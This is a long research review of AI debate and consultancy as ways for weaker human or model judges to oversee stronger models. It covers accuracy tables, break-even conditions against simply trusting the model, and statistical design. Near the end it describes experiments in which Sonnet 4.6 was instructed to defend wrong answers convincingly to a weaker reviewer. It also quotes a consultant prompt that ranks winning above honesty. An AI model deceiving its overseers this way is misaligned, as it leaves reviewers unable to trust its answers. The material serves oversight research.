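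The earlier experiments by Kenton and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether debate helps more when the debaters are more capable than the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debaters that were no better than it was. Gemma 7B faced much stronger debaters and still did worse with debate than alone, which suggests that a large gap in capability isn't enough if the judge can't use the arguments.

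### Rebuttals added nothing

Elasky and colleagues also ran debates that ended after the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, these shorter debates were as good as full ones, and the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. For Qwen3-4B, the later speeches switched 132 of 988 verdicts, most of them from rejection to approval, but its error rate barely changed.

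This fits the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which one round was as good as three. The short version is also cheaper than a full debate. For the Gemini pairing, a full debate cost about $0.49 per puzzle, the short version $0.13 and answer-only judging $0.06, not counting the cost of the original solution. A study of full debates should also test the short version, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the debaters' exchanges contributed anything.

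### How much five pairings can show

The critic-judge gap is smaller in both failures than in any of the three successes. With five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would produce this ordering by chance one time in ten. The researchers also considered other explanations before settling on this one, so the match is less surprising than if they had predicted it in advance.

General ability is another possible explanation, since debate worked in the three most capable pairings. The type of task may also matter, since both puzzle pairings succeeded while two of the three programming pairings failed. Elasky and colleagues therefore describe the gap explanation as a hypothesis that fits their experiments. The experiment with the larger Qwen judge supports it, but covers only one critic and one type of task.

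### A check to run before a study

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend testing the critic and the judge on a small labelled sample before using debate on a new kind of task. If the critic classifies solutions better than the judge, they recommend next running a few short debates to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

It is worth recording the results question by question, because the critic can only change the judge's verdict where they disagree. Suppose both mark the same 200 solutions:

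| | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone right | 140 | 10 |
| Judge alone wrong | 30 | 20 |

The judge is right on 75% and the critic on 85%. Debate can correct the judge on the 30 solutions where only the critic is right (15% of the total) and mislead it on the 10 where only the judge is right (5%). Let p be the share of the 30 on which the judge adopts the critic's verdict, and q the share of the 10. If the judge doesn't change its mind when the critic agrees with it, then

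gain from debate = 15p − 5q percentage points

A judge who always follows the critic has p = q = 1 and gains 10 points, which is the critic's lead. A judge who accepts 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones gains 11 points. The most any judge could gain is 15. Since the judges above ended up about as accurate as their critics, 10 points is a sensible first prediction. The experimenter can refine this prediction by estimating p and q from short debates on just the 40 disagreements.

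The formula also shows that debate can help even when the critic is no better than the judge. If each were right on 20 solutions that the other got wrong, the critic would have no lead, but a judge with p = 80% and q = 20% would still gain 6 points. A lead is necessary only for a judge who can't tell good objections from bad ones. When the critic has no lead, it makes sense to look at the disagreements before giving up on debate.

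The sample shouldn't be too small. If the critic and judge were equally good, a 30 to 10 split in their disagreements would be very unlikely (p ≈ 0.002). But 50 solutions might produce only 10 disagreements, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would then occur about one time in nine.

This check is less direct for debates with assigned sides, because the debaters don't give their own verdicts. The closest substitute for the critic's verdict is the answer the strong model gives when asked directly. Elasky and colleagues warn that their test doesn't apply straightforwardly to such debates.

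The labels in the sample also need to be reliable. In earlier experiments with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that judges accepted 90% of the supposedly wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 30% in answer-only judging. They traced this to faults in the benchmark. An automated review later flagged problems in 646 tasks. The instructions for one task called for dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one date fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions, and the judge approved them, but the benchmark counted the approval as a mistake.

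On mathematics problems, a judge's verdict can be scored wrongly even when the answer key is right. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct final answer through illogical steps, including on recently published olympiad problems. If a critic rightly objects to such a step and persuades the judge to reject the solution, the verdict counts as wrong under a key that contains only final answers. The researchers plan to use problems with a marking scheme for individual steps instead.

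## Judges asked before and after the debate

An experimenter can get judge-alone accuracy and debate accuracy from the same session. The judge reads the question and the options, picks an answer and rates their confidence, then reads the transcript and answers again. J is the share of first answers that are right. The design is mainly useful for human judges, since a model can answer in two fresh conversations instead.

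### What the design gains and risks

The main advantage of asking judges both before and after the debate is statistical power, because each judge serves as their own control. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 paper accepted at NeurIPS, 19 of 92 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one after reading a debate, and 4 switched the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time (p ≈ 0.003). If the same two accuracies had come from separate groups of 92, the p-value would be about 0.03. Separate groups would need about 200 people each, or 400 in total instead of 92, to match the precision of the paired design.

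As with paired questions, asking the same people twice reduces the standard error less when many answers change. In the paper's consultancy condition, 34 of 80 people switched, and the standard error of the change was 7.3 points, only slightly below the 7.9 points for two separate groups of 80.

Asking judges before the debate may also change their answers after it. A judge who has just picked a side may resist changing it after reading the transcript, which would make debate look less useful than it is for a judge who hasn't already answered. But a judge who gets the same question before and after an AI-written text may guess that the experimenters want them to change their mind. The first effect would make judges switch answers less often and the second more often, and researchers can't tell from the two scores alone which is stronger.

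Two extra groups of judges can measure how giving a first answer affects final accuracy and how often people switch answers without seeing any arguments. One group reads the debate without answering first, and its final accuracy is compared with that of the judges who did. The other answers twice, reading an unrelated text in between. Neither of the human debate studies below reports such groups.

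Regression to the mean is another problem. Unsure judges partly guess, so a group that guesses badly the first time will tend to do better the second time, even after reading a useless text. The effect is strongest when researchers select for judges who started wrong, for example by choosing questions because the judge got them wrong.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gives some idea of how often judges switch answers even when the consultant agrees with them. In 90 of its consultancy sessions, the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for it, but the judge still ended up right in 17 (19%). In another 135 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for it, but the judge ended up wrong in 14 (10%). Some of these judges may have noticed weak arguments or learned something by questioning the consultant, but part of the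 switching was probably noise.

A comparison condition with the same two questions helps control for noise and judges' guesses about the study's purpose, since these affect both conditions. Consultancy can be the comparison condition, but only if the two groups of judges start with about the same accuracy.

### People judging claims about science

The NeurIPS study used 100 items, ten on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Each item paired a true statement with a false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, or a single copy acted as an assigned consultant. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

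The researchers collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, but the main comparison uses only 172 of them. Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing it, so their scores also show the effect of debate alone.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | p, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
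| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

People started near or below 50% largely because of the design. Before the specific question, each person chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted roughly half the judges to hold the false belief, so they randomly removed people from the larger group where necessary. They also wrote each specific false statement to fit the false general one. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft were never developed will probably believe that the United States only funded research into them in the 1970s, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights.

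A false general belief led people to do worse than guessing. In the debate group, those who held one got 20% of the first answers right, compared with 62% for everyone else. The group's average depends on its mix of beliefs, so it is weak evidence of how the general public would do. Asking about the general belief first may also have encouraged people to choose the matching specific statement.

The debate group's lower initial accuracy has several possible causes. More of its members held false general beliefs (45 of 92, versus 32 of 80 in the consultancy group), but this accounts for only about 2 of the 10 points. Most of the gap comes from how people with false beliefs answered: 9 of 45 were right in the debate group and 12 of 32 in the consultancy group. Chance could explain the debate group's low initial accuracy, since a group with a true average of 50% would land at least as far from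 it as 41.3% about one time in eight. Pay also differed, averaging £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, which may have attracted different people or affected their effort.

Starting below 50% makes improvement easier, because even random switching corrects more answers than it makes wrong. If the 23 people who switched had been a random quarter of the debate group, accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. Random switching would produce 19 or more corrections only about 1% of the time, so the debates helped people tell the statements apart. But 16.3 points is probably too high an estimate of the gain.

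Pooling the three debate groups gives a better estimate. The 324 people in them went from 48.5% before the debate to 58.6% after it, a gain of 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 16.

The comparison with consultancy also depends on the method. Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size (p ≈ 0.24). Accuracy rose by 18.8 points more with debate, but part of that difference is due to the debate group's lower starting accuracy.

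### Keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones

One way to handle the unequal start is to analyze people who began with the right answer separately from those who began with the wrong one. The COVID-19 study allows the same analysis.

That study recruited 68 judges from 650 candidates, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 factual claims in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. GPT-4o, which had reference sources, argued as both debaters or as the consultant, and the judges could ask it questions. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points with debate and fell by 1.4 with consultancy.

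The percentages in this table follow from the number of switches in each study.

| Study and protocol | Right first answers kept | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 85% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 69% | 46% |
| Science, debate | 89% | 35% |
| Science, consultancy | 56% | 41% |

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy, but it led to higher accuracy because fewer people abandoned right answers. If a science group started at exactly 50% accuracy, these rates would bring it to about 62% after debate and 49% after consultancy, a lead of 14 points.

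The first answers also change the picture of who benefited in the COVID-19 study:

| Judges' prior beliefs | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream beliefs and for the other group. The researchers describe debate's benefit as greatest for people with mainstream beliefs because its lead over consultancy was larger in that group. That lead was larger because consultancy lowered their accuracy and raised the other group's. The difference between the groups may be noise, since the test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

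The COVID-19 judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates. After the first session, they knew they would get to answer again, so they may have put less effort into their first answers, which would lower J and exaggerate the gains. The science study avoided this by giving each person only one session.

Consultancy can also raise judges' confidence without making them more accurate. In the science study, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with a consultant, while accuracy fell slightly. With debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 and accuracy improved. In the COVID-19 study, judges had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

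### The same science questions with model judges

The science study also tested eight models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 again writing the debates. The p-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
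| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2's gain is the net result of 13 corrections and 2 new mistakes. The models judged each item twice, once with each order of the arguments, so the 13 corrections may count some items twice. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy with a consultant (84.38% to 76.56%) as with a debate.

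The order of the arguments had a large effect on the last three models, which are small and open-source. After a debate, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Testing only the first order would have suggested that debate raised Llama's accuracy by 9 points, and testing only the second that it cut accuracy by 32. Gemma did worse after a debate than unaided in both orders.

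The researchers wrote a true or false general belief into each model judge's instructions to get judges that started near 50%. The AI judges mentioned earlier, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a consultant, were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 assigned true beliefs. Debate moved this model further towards its assigned belief, raising accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when it was false. By contrast, debate raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

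These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judge to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how a model balances the two instructions.

Without assigned beliefs, every model did better unaided than people did after a debate. Even Qwen, at 68.2%, beat the best human group, at 63.0%, and GPT-5.2 was 27 points ahead of the main debate group. The items are comparable because people and models chose between the same pairs of statements and the researchers randomly assigned people to subtopics within each topic. Sampling error for 92 people is about 10 points either way, too little to explain a gap of 27. Balancing the human group by belief doesn't explain the gap either, because people with true general beliefs still reached only 70% after a debate.

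The researchers suggest that the facts had probably appeared in the models' training data. Items that are hard for people can therefore be easy for models. A person who copied GPT-5.2's unaided answers would have done better than one who read the debate. The study does not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 itself would have answered correctly, so it provides no value for S.

In the COVID-19 study, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and 78.5% when it played a particular person whose beliefs the debaters knew. The main comparison of model judges gives only final accuracies, so it doesn't show how much of the 78.5% came from debate.

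### People who defer to an adviser

A judge whose answer improves after the debate may only have adopted the view of a better-informed adviser, so the improvement doesn't show that the judge evaluated the arguments well.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people answered four questions each on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, before and after chatting with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's own 75% (p = 0.007).

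People distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. Their probabilities shifted enough to move someone from 50% to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, and to 69% when it was wrong. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer even though the model had answered wrongly when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat. In another 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that deceives consistently.

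In their second study, 106 freelancers gave a probability for each question three times: before seeing any help, after reading GPT-4's answer and explanation, and after about 20 minutes of online research. They each worked through 48 questions and knew that the model was right most of the time, but not always. Half of them also got research questions written by GPT-4, which made no significant difference to accuracy (73% with them and 74% without).

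The middle measurement separates the effect of the advice from that of the research. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than they had been just after reading it, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, since people who found support for one of the model's claims may have come to trust its conclusion more. Alternatively, online sources may mislead non-experts on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

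A separate group of 10 people researched the questions with no AI help and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, and their individual scores ranged from 50% to 90%. But the result shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. The freelancers with AI help started only slightly above 50%, and comparing their first and last answers would not have separated the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of the research. Debate judges also spend extra time on the question between their two answers, so a study could include a group that spends the same time thinking without a transcript.

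Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an assistant did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions from MMLU, conversations that led to a right answer had fewer human turns on average than those that led to a wrong one (4.5 versus 5.6). This suggested that people followed a simple strategy of answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. Harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the turn counts don't prove it.

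A person who defers to the model only on questions they can't answer can be more accurate than either would be alone, even without checking any arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, which gives 65% accuracy alone. If the model is right 75% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, deferring on the unknown 70% gives 30% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%.

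If judges give an answer and a confidence rating before hearing the arguments, the experimenter can compare their final answers with a rule that keeps each confident first answer and replaces the rest with the adviser's. If the final answers are no more accurate than the rule's, the study has no evidence that the judges gained anything from weighing the arguments. A separate judge-alone group doesn't allow this comparison, because the rule uses the first answers of the same people who later heard the advice.

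The COVID-19 judges often deferred to their consultant, even though it was wrong half the time. In the 223 sessions where it argued against their first answer, 133 judges (60%) switched. They switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when it was wrong. Switching was more common than resistance, though the researchers say that disagreement frequently triggered resistance.

### Does debate help by supplying what the judge lacks?

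*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief. This could explain why the people in its experiment gained from debate while most models, which probably knew most of the facts already, did not. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge could not have known what was in the hidden story, and debate raised its accuracy by 28 points.

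The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the debaters are ahead of the judge, but not too far ahead. They call this interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 all had about 85% accuracy before the debate, but afterwards GPT-5.2 corrected 43% of its wrong answers, GPT-4o 30% and Claude Sonnet 4 only 18%. The small open-source models had the most to learn and still got worse. A judge also has to be able to use the arguments, as Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues found on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem.

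People with false general beliefs improved from 20% to 44% after debate, while people with true ones improved from 62% to 70%. The larger gain among people with false beliefs seems to contradict the explanation, but they also had more room to improve. Their wrong answers about an unfamiliar technology may also have been closer to guesses than to firm beliefs, since their average confidence beforehand was only 61 out of 100.

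The COVID-19 study offers some support. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that people held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with strong confidence. Regression to the mean would produce a similar pattern, because guesses are easier to change for any reason, but it should also make people abandon right answers they were unsure of, and they abandoned only 12% of those after debate. The low-confidence percentages are very rough, since they could come from counts as small as 8 of 13 and 2 of 17.

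Researchers could test this explanation directly by randomly assigning people to read either nothing or a plausible but false article before their first answer, then correcting the article's false claims at the end of the study. If the explanation is right, debate should correct a larger share of the wrong answers among those who read nothing.

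## Comparing debate with the strong model's own answer

Anyone who can run a debate between two copies of a strong model can also ask that model the question directly and accept its answer. This takes one model call and no judge, and the answers have accuracy S. If the judge's accuracy after a debate is below S, accepting the model's direct answer would have worked better, at least as long as the model is honest.

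### How to measure S

The experimenter gives the debater model the same questions and answer options as in the debates and scores its replies. The model should have the same information it has when debating. For hidden-text tasks, Kenton and colleagues therefore let it read the article, and for the other tasks they gave it only the question.

To get the strong model's own answer, researchers must ask it the question in a fresh conversation, without assigning it a side to defend. The study's consultant prompt included the warning that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", so readers can't tell from a consultant's argument which answer the model would give if asked directly.

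The study's debaters could also think privately before writing each argument. If the direct prompt allows only "1" or "2", S may understate what the debaters know, especially in mathematics, which would make debate look better than it should. Letting the model reason before it answers is fairer. To match computation as well, an experimenter could take a majority vote over 30 direct answers, because each debate in the study's main experiments took 30 calls to the strong model.

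The experimenter should save the model's answer to each question as well as its total score, because the comparison with debate depends on how the judge does on the questions the model gets wrong.

### The break-even condition

Let r be the judge's accuracy after a debate on questions the strong model answers correctly, and w its accuracy on questions the model gets wrong. Then

debate accuracy = S × r + (1 − S) × w

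Someone who trusts the model gets all of the first group right and none of the second. Debate beats trust only if

(1 − S) × w > S × (1 − r)

The left side is the share of questions on which the judge corrects the model, and the right side is the share on which the judge rejects the model's correct answer.

Suppose the model is right on 84 of 100 questions and the judge corrects half of the 16 mistakes, a gain of 8 questions. For debate to beat the model's own answers, the judge must reject fewer than 8 of the 84 correct ones, so r must exceed 90.5%. The table gives the r that debate needs at other values. The first three rows use the model's accuracy on Kenton and colleagues' three types of task, and the last uses a hypothetical model with near-perfect accuracy on a benchmark.

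| S | w = 25% | w = 50% | w = 75% | w = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% (hidden text) | 96.6% | 93.2% | 89.8% | 86.4% |
| 84% (shared information, text only) | 95.2% | 90.5% | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| 71% (images) | 89.8% | 79.6% | 69.4% | 59.2% |
| 98% (invented) | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |

When a question has two answer options and the judge and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. To be more accurate than the model overall, the judge must therefore be right in more than half of these disagreements. An experimenter can count the disagreements and apply McNemar's test to them.

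Detecting a small difference in accuracy between debate and the strong model's own answer takes many questions. Suppose S is 84%, r is 90% and w is 60%. On 640 questions, the judge would correct about 61 mistakes and reject about 54 right answers, so debate would be 1.2 points more accurate. A split of 61 to 54 could easily occur by chance (p ≈ 0.58), and a study would need roughly 9,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

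### Judges who caught more mistakes but rejected more right answers

The split between r and w comes from Kenton and colleagues' open debates, in which one debater (the protagonist) defends the model's direct answer. The researchers reused existing debates and marked which debater defended the direct answer, so accuracy in open debate is almost exactly the same as in ordinary debate.

In debate, judges did a little worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues see this as an advantage of debate, because a weak judge most needs to notice when the stronger model is wrong.

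But a large gain on the model's mistakes can change overall accuracy less than a small loss on its correct answers, because there are far fewer mistakes. At S = 84%, each percentage point of r affects overall accuracy as much as 5.25 points of w. The ratio is 7.3 at S = 88% and 2.4 at S = 71%. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and the weaker judges again did better with open consultancy.

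Open consultancy did well here because the judges mostly agreed with a consultant who was usually right. The researchers report that judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. If a judge accepts a share a of the consultant's answers in both cases, its accuracy is

S × a + (1 − S) × (1 − a) = S − (1 − a)(2S − 1)

When the strong model is right more than half the time, a judge that accepts its right and wrong answers at the same rate can't be more accurate than the model itself, whose accuracy is S. At S = 84%, such a judge scores 77.2% if it accepts 90% of the answers, and it would gain almost seven points by accepting all of them.

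Gemini 1.5 Pro was both a judge and the debater, so S is its accuracy when it answers alone with the full information. Its results as a judge therefore show how debate itself compares with S, and the table lists them side by side. The other judges were less accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The comparisons are approximate because they are based on the order of the scores.

| Tasks | S | Debate, Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge | Debate, weaker judges |
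|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | below S | lower still |
| Shared information, text only | 84% | below S | lower still |
| Images | 71% | no significant difference from S (p = 0.11) | – |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong more often than right on both kinds of text task when it read a debate and chose a different answer from the one it would have given directly with the full information.

The design puts debate at one disadvantage, because the judges didn't know which debater was defending the model's own answer, and someone who trusts the model does know that answer. If r is 85%, w is 50% and S is 84%, the protagonist is still right 61% of the time when the judge sides with its opponent. A judge who knew which debater was the protagonist, and how often its answers are right, would need stronger evidence before overruling it. An experimenter could give judges this information and test whether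 their accuracy then exceeds S, although some judges might agree with the protagonist every time.

The two-option format probably helps debate. Whenever the model's direct answer is wrong, the other option is correct, and the rules require a debater to argue for it. On an open question, the opposing debater would have to find the right answer itself, even though it is a copy of the model that just answered incorrectly.

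### Roger's comment and the error it exposed

In a comment on the first version of the study, Fabien Roger raised a puzzling result. On the tasks without a hidden text, judges seemed about as accurate with open consultancy as they were alone, yet a judge weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. Roger thought the judges' suspicion had cancelled out most of the benefit. He considered the suspicion legitimate, since a judge can't know that the consultant is honest.

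Kenton replied that the comment had led the team to find a mistake in its code. The code had used the judge model's direct answer, instead of the consultant's, to decide which side an open consultant would take. After the correction, weak judges scored roughly S with open consultancy, which was higher than their score with open debate. Debate accuracy didn't change.

The mistake explains the original pattern. A judge who nearly always agrees with the consultant is about as accurate as whichever model chose the consultant's answer. Open consultancy accuracy was therefore near J when the code had the judge model choose, and near S when the strong model chose. Reporting J and S next to the open consultancy result makes this kind of error much easier to spot.

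Open debate did somewhat worse than open consultancy, which Kenton acknowledged was a bad sign. He thought fully open debate, in which both debaters may choose the same side, would probably be a better comparison. Elasky and colleagues later allowed this by letting the critic agree with the proposer.

Roger was not surprised that judges did badly when the consultant believed something false. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and doesn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. Even if it works perfectly, the judge is only as accurate as the strong model answering on its own (S). Debate could in principle exceed S, but in this study the judges rejected too many right answers for that to happen.

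### Approving every solution

When a judge labels a strong model's solutions as right or wrong, trusting the model can mean approving all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles in Elasky and colleagues' study, so a judge who approved all of its solutions would be 62.5% accurate.

The same rule scores much worse on macro-F1, as it did for Qwen3.5-122B's programs. Here the F1 score is 0.769 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.385. If the proposer is right a share S of the time, the rule's macro-F1 is S/(1 + S), which cannot exceed 0.5 however accurate the proposer is.

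Accuracy and macro-F1 can even rank policies in opposite orders. Labelling these solutions by coin toss would average 50% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 0.49. Approving every solution would give a higher accuracy but a lower macro-F1. Elasky and colleagues had good reasons for using macro-F1, but readers also need the accuracy of approving everything to tell whether the judge is worth having.

The break-even condition applies here too, with r as the share of right solutions the judge accepts and w as the share of wrong ones it rejects. These figures follow from the error rates after a full debate:

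| Strong model and judge | Accuracy of approving everything | r | w | r needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 100% | 78% | 53% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 99% | 53% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 95% | 67% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 95% | 58% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 88% | 57% | 69% |

In all five pairings, judges were more accurate with debate than if they had approved everything, by 12 to 29 points. This is weak evidence for debate, because the judges also beat approving everything when they saw no arguments, by 2.5 to 16 points. The gpt-oss judge, for example, was 15 points more accurate with debate than if it had approved everything, but no more accurate than it was alone.

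Blanket approval also uses only the strong model's ability to solve problems, though the model can check solutions too. A better test of trust is to ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the proposed solution is correct and accept its verdict. For labelling solutions, this is the more demanding version of S. The critic's initial decision to agree or disagree is close to this check, since the critic makes it before any speeches. As noted above, judges who read a debate were only about as accurate as the critic.

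### A person deciding whether to accept one answer

Outside an experiment, a user often has one answer from one model and must decide whether to rely on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies this case. The user can't produce the answer but can check parts of it, such as whether two sessions in a proposed conference schedule overlap. Each passed check adds evidence, and the user accepts the answer once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. If a check fails, the user rejects the answer.

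More checks catch more wrong answers, but they also give a right answer more chances to fail, because the model may explain a step badly or the user may make a mistake. In one of the paper's examples, a person checks the product of two matrices with a quick randomised test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Under the paper's assumptions about how reliably a person carries out each test, someone who runs five tests accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91.1% of the time.

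If those limits were the actual rates, r would be 91.1% and w 96.7%. Solving the break-even condition for S shows when such a review labels more answers correctly than trust does:

S < w / (1 − r + w)

Here the limit is about 92%. With a single test of the same reliability, r would be about 98% and w only 50%, but the limit would rise to 96%. A user with a very accurate model should therefore check less if the only aim is to label as many answers correctly as possible.

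The paper also reports simulations in which one model answers a question and a weaker model, playing the user, challenges the answer and then accepts or rejects it. An answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it. The simulations used the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's very hard science questions, and 513 questions from the even harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

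| Questions | Answering model, reviewer | Initial answers right (S) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 77% | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96% | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
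| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

On GPQA, Haiku accepted 101 right answers and rejected 40 wrong ones, so it judged 141 of the 198 answers correctly. Accepting every answer would have been correct for 151. The other two GPQA reviewers also did worse on this measure than accepting every answer, even though GPT-5.4-mini accepted only two wrong ones.

The count gives equal weight to losing a right answer and accepting a wrong one, but in practice one is often worse than the other. Suppose accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one is worth −L, and not accepting is worth 0. Haiku's review loses 50 right answers and avoids 40 wrong ones, so it beats accepting every answer when L is above 50/40 = 1.25. It must also beat ignoring the model, which requires L to be below 101/7, or about 14.

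| Questions | Answering model, reviewer | Review beats accepting everything if L is above | Review beats accepting nothing if L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 14 |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 1.6 | 42 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 16 | 36 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 1.4 |

For Sonnet and Haiku on HLE, no value of L meets both conditions. Haiku accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so a user would always do better with one of the blanket rules. The limits for the Gemini pairing on GPQA are very uncertain because the model got only eight questions wrong. None of the figures includes the cost of the review.

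A user could also let the reviewer raise its challenges and then trust the model's final answer. On GPQA, this would have changed the number of right answers only slightly, from 151 to 147 for Sonnet, from 153 to 154 for GPT-5.4 and from 190 to 187 for Gemini. On HLE, the number would have risen from 96 to 103 for Sonnet and from 215 to 234 for GPT-5.5.

No people took part in these simulations, so they don't show how a human reviewer would do. But in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people who chatted with a model also did worse than they would have by copying its direct answers.

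### When the model can't be trusted

Trusting the model is only as reliable as the model's behavior. If the model starts to deceive its users, someone who copies its answers can't notice, because w is by definition zero under that policy. S is measured on a test with known answers, and a model that behaves well on the test might not do so elsewhere.

Honesty training may have made Kenton and colleagues' models argue poorly for false answers, and it also affects this comparison. It probably raised S. When the model's direct answer was right, a weak opponent would have made it easier for the judge to keep that answer, which raises r. When the direct answer was wrong, the opponent had to defend a correct answer that the model had not given itself, which may have lowered w. The researchers suggest repeating the study with models trained only to be helpful.

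A judge who scores below trust in a test can still be useful as protection against a drop in the strong model's accuracy. When S is 84%, the judge with r = 85% and w = 50% scores 79.4%, which is 4.6 points below trust. If r and w stay the same, the judge beats trust once S falls below 77% and leads by 17.5 points at S = 50%.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports two further tests, on GPQA, of deliberate deception. In both, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku, which was not told this, accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers in the first test. It accepted 18 in the second, where the researchers also told Sonnet that the reviewer was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence.

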